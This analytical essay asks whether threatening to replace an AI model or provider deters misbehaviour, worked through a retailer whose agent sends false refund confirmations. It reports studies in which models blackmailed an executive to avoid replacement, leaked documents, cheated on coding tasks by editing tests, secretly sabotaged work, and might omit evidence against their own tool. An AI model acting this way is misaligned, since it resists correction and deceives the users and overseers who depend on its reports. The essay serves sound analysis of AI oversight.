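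Customers who switch easily are also worth less to keep. An account that earns the provider $10,000 a month and has a 10 percent chance of leaving each month lasts ten months on average, so it is worth about $100,000. If the chance of leaving is 50 percent, it lasts two months on average and is worth about $20,000. Gateways and routers make a threat to leave easier to carry out, but a deployer that uses them to switch at every price cut gives the provider less reason to respond to the threat.

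### Rewarding good conduct

Schelling argued that a threat needs a matching assurance. A guard who threatens to shoot an intruder for taking another step must also convince the intruder that he won't be shot if he stands still. An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

The retailer could promise to leave its refunds with the incumbent as long as the audits are clean and no rival is more than 20 percent cheaper. If that cuts the chance of dropping a well-behaved provider from 50 to 10 percent, misbehaviour raises the provider's chance of being dropped by 54 percentage points instead of 30, and the $50,000 repair is again worth its cost to the provider. The retailer gives up some savings, so the promise makes sense only if honest refund messages are worth more to it than those savings.

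Inaccurate audits also weaken the assurance. The hasty block list described earlier would often drop a model that kept well within the limit. A more lenient rule avoids this but leaves room for some dishonesty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) calculates how much in a simulated marketplace, where AI sellers lose reputation when buyers complain. The rule ignores complaints up to a margin above the rate expected from mistakes alone. The share of dishonest messages that it lets through unpunished is

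m × p_false / (p_det − p_false),

where p_det is the chance that a dishonest message draws a complaint, p_false is the chance that an honest one does, and m is the margin. With a 20 percent margin, a 60 percent chance of catching dishonesty and a 5 percent chance of a mistaken complaint, the rule tolerates about 1.8 percent. If buyers catch only 30 percent of dishonest messages, it tolerates 4 percent. If mistaken complaints rise to 20 percent instead, it tolerates 10 percent. A harsher penalty wouldn't change these figures, because a seller within the margin pays no penalty at all.

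The AI seller in the simulation was bad at exploiting this margin. When told to stay just within it, the seller overshot, with fabrication rates of 47 to 77 percent, and its reputation collapsed. Relying on later models to make the same mistake would be risky.

### What one customer's exit costs a provider

The retailer pays its provider $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), so the retailer would have provided less than one dollar in every 230,000. Even the Pentagon's contract, which had a ceiling of $200 million, was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. That revenue had been growing more than tenfold a year, a pace that would add $200 million to the annual figure in less than three days.

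A provider has much more reason to act if many customers would leave over the same fault. Suppose a repair costs $3 million and each account earns the provider $30,000 a year. If misbehaviour raises the chance that a customer leaves by 30 percentage points, the provider can expect to lose an average of $9,000 a year per customer, so about 330 such customers would justify the repair within a year. At 60 percentage points, about 170 would be enough. A large provider could easily have that many, but they would all have to notice the fault and blame the model for it.

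The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how much more a provider could lose if many customers left rather than one. The supply-chain designation could force other government contractors to stop using Claude (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue might be at risk from defence work alone. He put the possible loss across the whole business at "multiple billions", depending on how broadly other customers interpreted the designation (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). Even if Anthropic overstated its losses in court, losing other customers could plausibly cost it several times as much as losing the Pentagon.

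Anthropic kept its limits on military use anyway. A company that has defended a policy in public may lose customers and staff by abandoning it, so G can be large as well. A company has much less to lose by fixing false refund messages, because nobody would defend them.

An ordinary retailer can't order other companies to leave a provider, but it could share its incident reports with them. One retailer would need 120 weeks to collect the 3,000 clean checks on a substitute, while forty similar retailers pooling their results could do it in three. They would also see each other's incidents, so a provider couldn't treat each complaint as an isolated problem with one customer's software.

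Retailers have reasons to stay silent, though. A retailer that reports false refund messages admits that it misled its shoppers, and its competitors benefit from the warning without paying for the audit. A rival provider might also plant false reports. An industry body could reduce these problems by removing the retailers' names and requiring a payment record for each incident.

### How much pressure the market exerts

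One argument for market pressure is that a provider sells the same model to thousands of companies, so a single repair can protect all those accounts. A provider's reputation also affects whether it wins new customers. If revenue grows tenfold from one year to the next, nine-tenths of the second year's revenue is new business, and a provider known for deceptive models could lose much of it without any existing customer leaving.

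Providers can fix a fault that embarrasses them. In 2025, researchers, including several at Anthropic, reported that Claude and other models sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulations to avoid being replaced. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released that October, has scored zero on the company's test for this behaviour, according to The Next Web (2026). But Anthropic itself helped to find and publicise the fault, and there is no sign that it was responding to customers who threatened to leave, so the episode is little evidence that customers can force such a change.

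Market pressure may fail because customers see little of a model's misbehavior. They can compare speed and price immediately, but they may discover deception only months later, or never. If they do discover it, they may find that every rival's model has the same fault, and then no provider loses business by ignoring it. A provider can also keep an unhappy customer by offering a discount.

A threat can make misbehaviour harder to detect. Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders respond to the risk of punishment by offending less often or more carefully. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares this to experiments in which penalising what a model wrote in its visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A provider that trains its model to draw fewer complaints could similarly end up with one that deceives people more convincingly.

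Market pressure is therefore most likely to work on faults that are common and easy to check. False refund messages are a good candidate because payment records show whether the money went out. The case for market pressure is much weaker when a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, or only when nobody is likely to look.

### What it would take to deter a model

A threat to drop a model could change the model's behavior only if the model had information about the threat, had a tendency to act in ways that keep it in use, and connected its conduct with the customer's decision. A model can be said to care about being replaced if it has this tendency, whether or not it has feelings.

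The retailer could put its threat in the incumbent model's prompt. But when the retailer drops the model, the requests just stop, so the model can't learn from being dropped unless someone uses the record in later training.

A model's conduct in one conversation will also rarely decide whether it is dropped. Suppose the retailer blocks any model that sends more than ten false confirmations in 10,000 requests. One more false confirmation changes the outcome only if the model sends exactly ten others. For a model that averages two per thousand requests, the chance of that is about 0.6 percent. The incentive would be stronger for a model that treated its choice as a policy, since the same model handles all 10,000 requests and will probably behave similarly in similar cases.

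It is uncertain whether models care enough about being replaced for the threat to change their behaviour. Much writing on AI risk assumes that capable agents would resist being shut down, because an agent that is switched off can't pursue its goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that such assumptions need more defence than they have received. The argument that the threat of switching would make models behave better relies on a similar assumption, because the threat gives a model no reason to change if it is indifferent to being replaced.

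Even a model that did care might lose little when the retailer left, because it would still work for thousands of other companies. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model, even after retirement, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* also promises to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but doesn't commit Anthropic to acting on them. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement.

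Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying users can still choose the model in Claude's app, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter after it expressed interest in sharing its reflections. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no similar promise for other models. It also acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers. Those answers may therefore not show how the model would act under a threat.

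These commitments probably weaken any deterrent effect of replacement. Anthropic made them partly for safety, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A model that loses less by being replaced has less reason to resist. But *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a promise to preserve a copy can persuade a model to accept shutdown only if the copy shares its goals. A model whose goal was to finish a particular project might gain nothing from a copy that sat in storage while someone else cancelled the project.

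Even a well-behaved model doesn't stay in service for long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to make room for new ones. On 30 September 2026 the company gave developers two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model will be replaced within a year or two however well it behaves, misbehaviour can at most shorten the time it has left.

### Tests in which models faced replacement

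The best-known experiments on replacement come from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model managed a company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon, which would also end its work towards its assigned goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Misconduct nearly disappeared when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over its goal.

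The executive was going to replace the model however well it behaved, so these results don't show that a threat to replace a misbehaving model would fail. Blackmail was the model's only apparent way to lower the chance of being replaced, so the difference in the deterrence condition was negative, and a model that cared about staying in use had a reason to misbehave. A retailer creates the same incentive if it tells its model that it will be replaced on Friday regardless of how it behaves.

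Critics doubt that such scenarios reveal much about ordinary use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that researchers seem to have written many of them in ways that encourage unethical behaviour. If so, the results show that a model can behave badly, but not how often it would do so in a less contrived setting. One version of the blackmail test gives the critics some support. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested.

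Later work at Anthropic also suggests that the models were partly acting as AI characters do in fiction. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and they think the model treated the prompt as the start of a drama. If so, the high rates are less informative about normal work, but a model that acts like a fictional villain while it has access to a company's email can still do real damage.

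In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the tests more realistic. They wrote 35 scenarios in seven industries and ran each one 25 times on ten models, most of them newer. While doing routine office tasks, the agent came across an opportunity for misconduct and, in its emails or files, a threat such as a planned shutdown, the loss of a tool or reduced access to data. The table compares how often some of the models misbehaved with the opportunity alone and with both the opportunity and the threat.

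| Model | Opportunity only (percent) | Threat and opportunity (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.4 | 33.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Threats made some of the ten models behave much worse and hardly affected others. None behaved much better. This suggests that telling a model it might be replaced carries some risk. It isn't direct evidence of how models would respond to a penalty for misconduct because, as in the 2025 tests, misconduct was usually a way to escape the threat.

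One of the scenarios closely resembles a decision to switch. An insurance company is comparing its agent's fraud-detection tool with a rival system, and the rival has done better. The agent writes the summary for the committee that will choose between them, so it can leave out the evidence against its own tool. A deployer can avoid this by having someone else write the summary.

### How models respond to penalties and inspection

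In Ozer and Nti's *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents worked on 20 small programming tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or wrote code that broke the specification in order to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. Among the three other models in the main experiment, the cheating rate was 68 percent with no added pressure, 67 percent with a threat of shutdown, and 86 percent with repeated criticism for failing.

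The shutdown threat was there to put pressure on the agents, not to punish cheating, so it doesn't test the optimistic argument directly. Some agents also received a notice that a human auditor would review every change, which comes closer to a test of detection. The results varied widely:

| Model | Cheated without the notice (percent) | Cheated with the notice (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 75 |
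| Kimi K3 | 95 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67 | 63 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 100 |

When DeepSeek and Qwen cheated, they considered the risk of detection much more often if they had seen the auditor notice. One Qwen agent reasoned that a human auditor would understand why it had to change the test. Thinking about detection is evidently not enough to deter a model. These comparisons between models were exploratory. The planned tests of pressure and the auditor notice across all five original models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

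A clear instruction worked far better than either the threat or the notice. Ozer and Nti added a short passage saying that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. With that passage, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. The retailer should probably try the same approach first and tell its agent exactly what to write when a refund fails.

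Models can respond strongly to penalties in some settings. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how 12 models chose a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to be certified, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and an uncertified one charged $2,800. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed every time when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine. It obeyed only 34 percent of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, and every time when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200.

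The small fine apparently replaced a rule with a low price for breaking it. Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar effect in people in a 2000 study, in which parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness. A retailer might likewise get worse behaviour from its model by warning it of a small chance of replacement than by simply telling it not to confirm failed refunds.

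News of an actual penalty had the opposite effect on several models. With a more neutrally worded rule and a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast chose a certified supplier 8 percent of the time. Adding the news that another company had been fined raised that to 92 percent. But in these tests the company would pay the fine, which a model trained to help its employer has reason to avoid. It is an open question whether a model would react as strongly to news that another model had been replaced.

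There is little sign of deterrence outside experiments either. Lemieux and Abouzeid examined 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules during training or evaluation, in some cases by reaching real computer systems. They found no evidence that the agents had anticipated sanctions, as classical deterrence requires. Their sample includes only agents that broke a rule, so it would miss any that held back for fear of the consequences.

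The evidence that training changes a model's behavior is clearer than the evidence that threats do. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like those in the tests. This cut its rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement. None of this training relied on the threat of replacement.

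A model that does well on familiar tests can still misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. One run of the laboratory scenario by Lynch and colleagues also suggests that penalising a model's objections may lead it to resist secretly. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned that it had twice objected openly to the experiment and that a manager had then restricted its right to post. It reasoned that open resistance would fail and secretly sabotaged the work. A single run can't show that the restriction caused the sabotage, but penalising objections is a poor way to encourage openness.

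### When replacement deters nobody

A deployer can reply that it doesn't need to deter anyone. Criminologists distinguish deterrence from incapacitation, which prevents an offender from offending again, for example by imprisoning him. In the original example, the retailer saves $30,000 a month by moving its refund desk to a better model, even if the old model was never told about the threat and the old provider never notices the lost account.

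This is the best reason to keep a substitute ready, and it requires far less than the optimistic argument does. The retailer has to detect the fault and find a model without it, but doesn't have to influence a company with thousands of other customers or rely on a model's desire to stay in use.

But replacing the model protects the retailer only from later harm. A deployer has time to react to an agent that sends one false refund message a week, but an agent that deletes a live database may do most of its damage in a minute. Limiting what the agent can do helps much more against that kind of harm than replacing it the next day. Other companies that use the old model also remain exposed unless the retailer warns them or the provider fixes the fault.

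The retailer may also switch to a model that deceives just as often but is caught less often. Suppose two models each send 20 false confirmations a month, and the audit catches 18 of the incumbent's but only 4 of the substitute's. The retailer would switch and think the problem had largely gone away, while its shoppers received as many false messages as before. If many customers did the same, providers would earn more from models whose deception was harder to notice, even if nobody intended that. Tests with deliberately failed refunds make this mistake less likely, because the retailer knows in advance that any confirmation is false.
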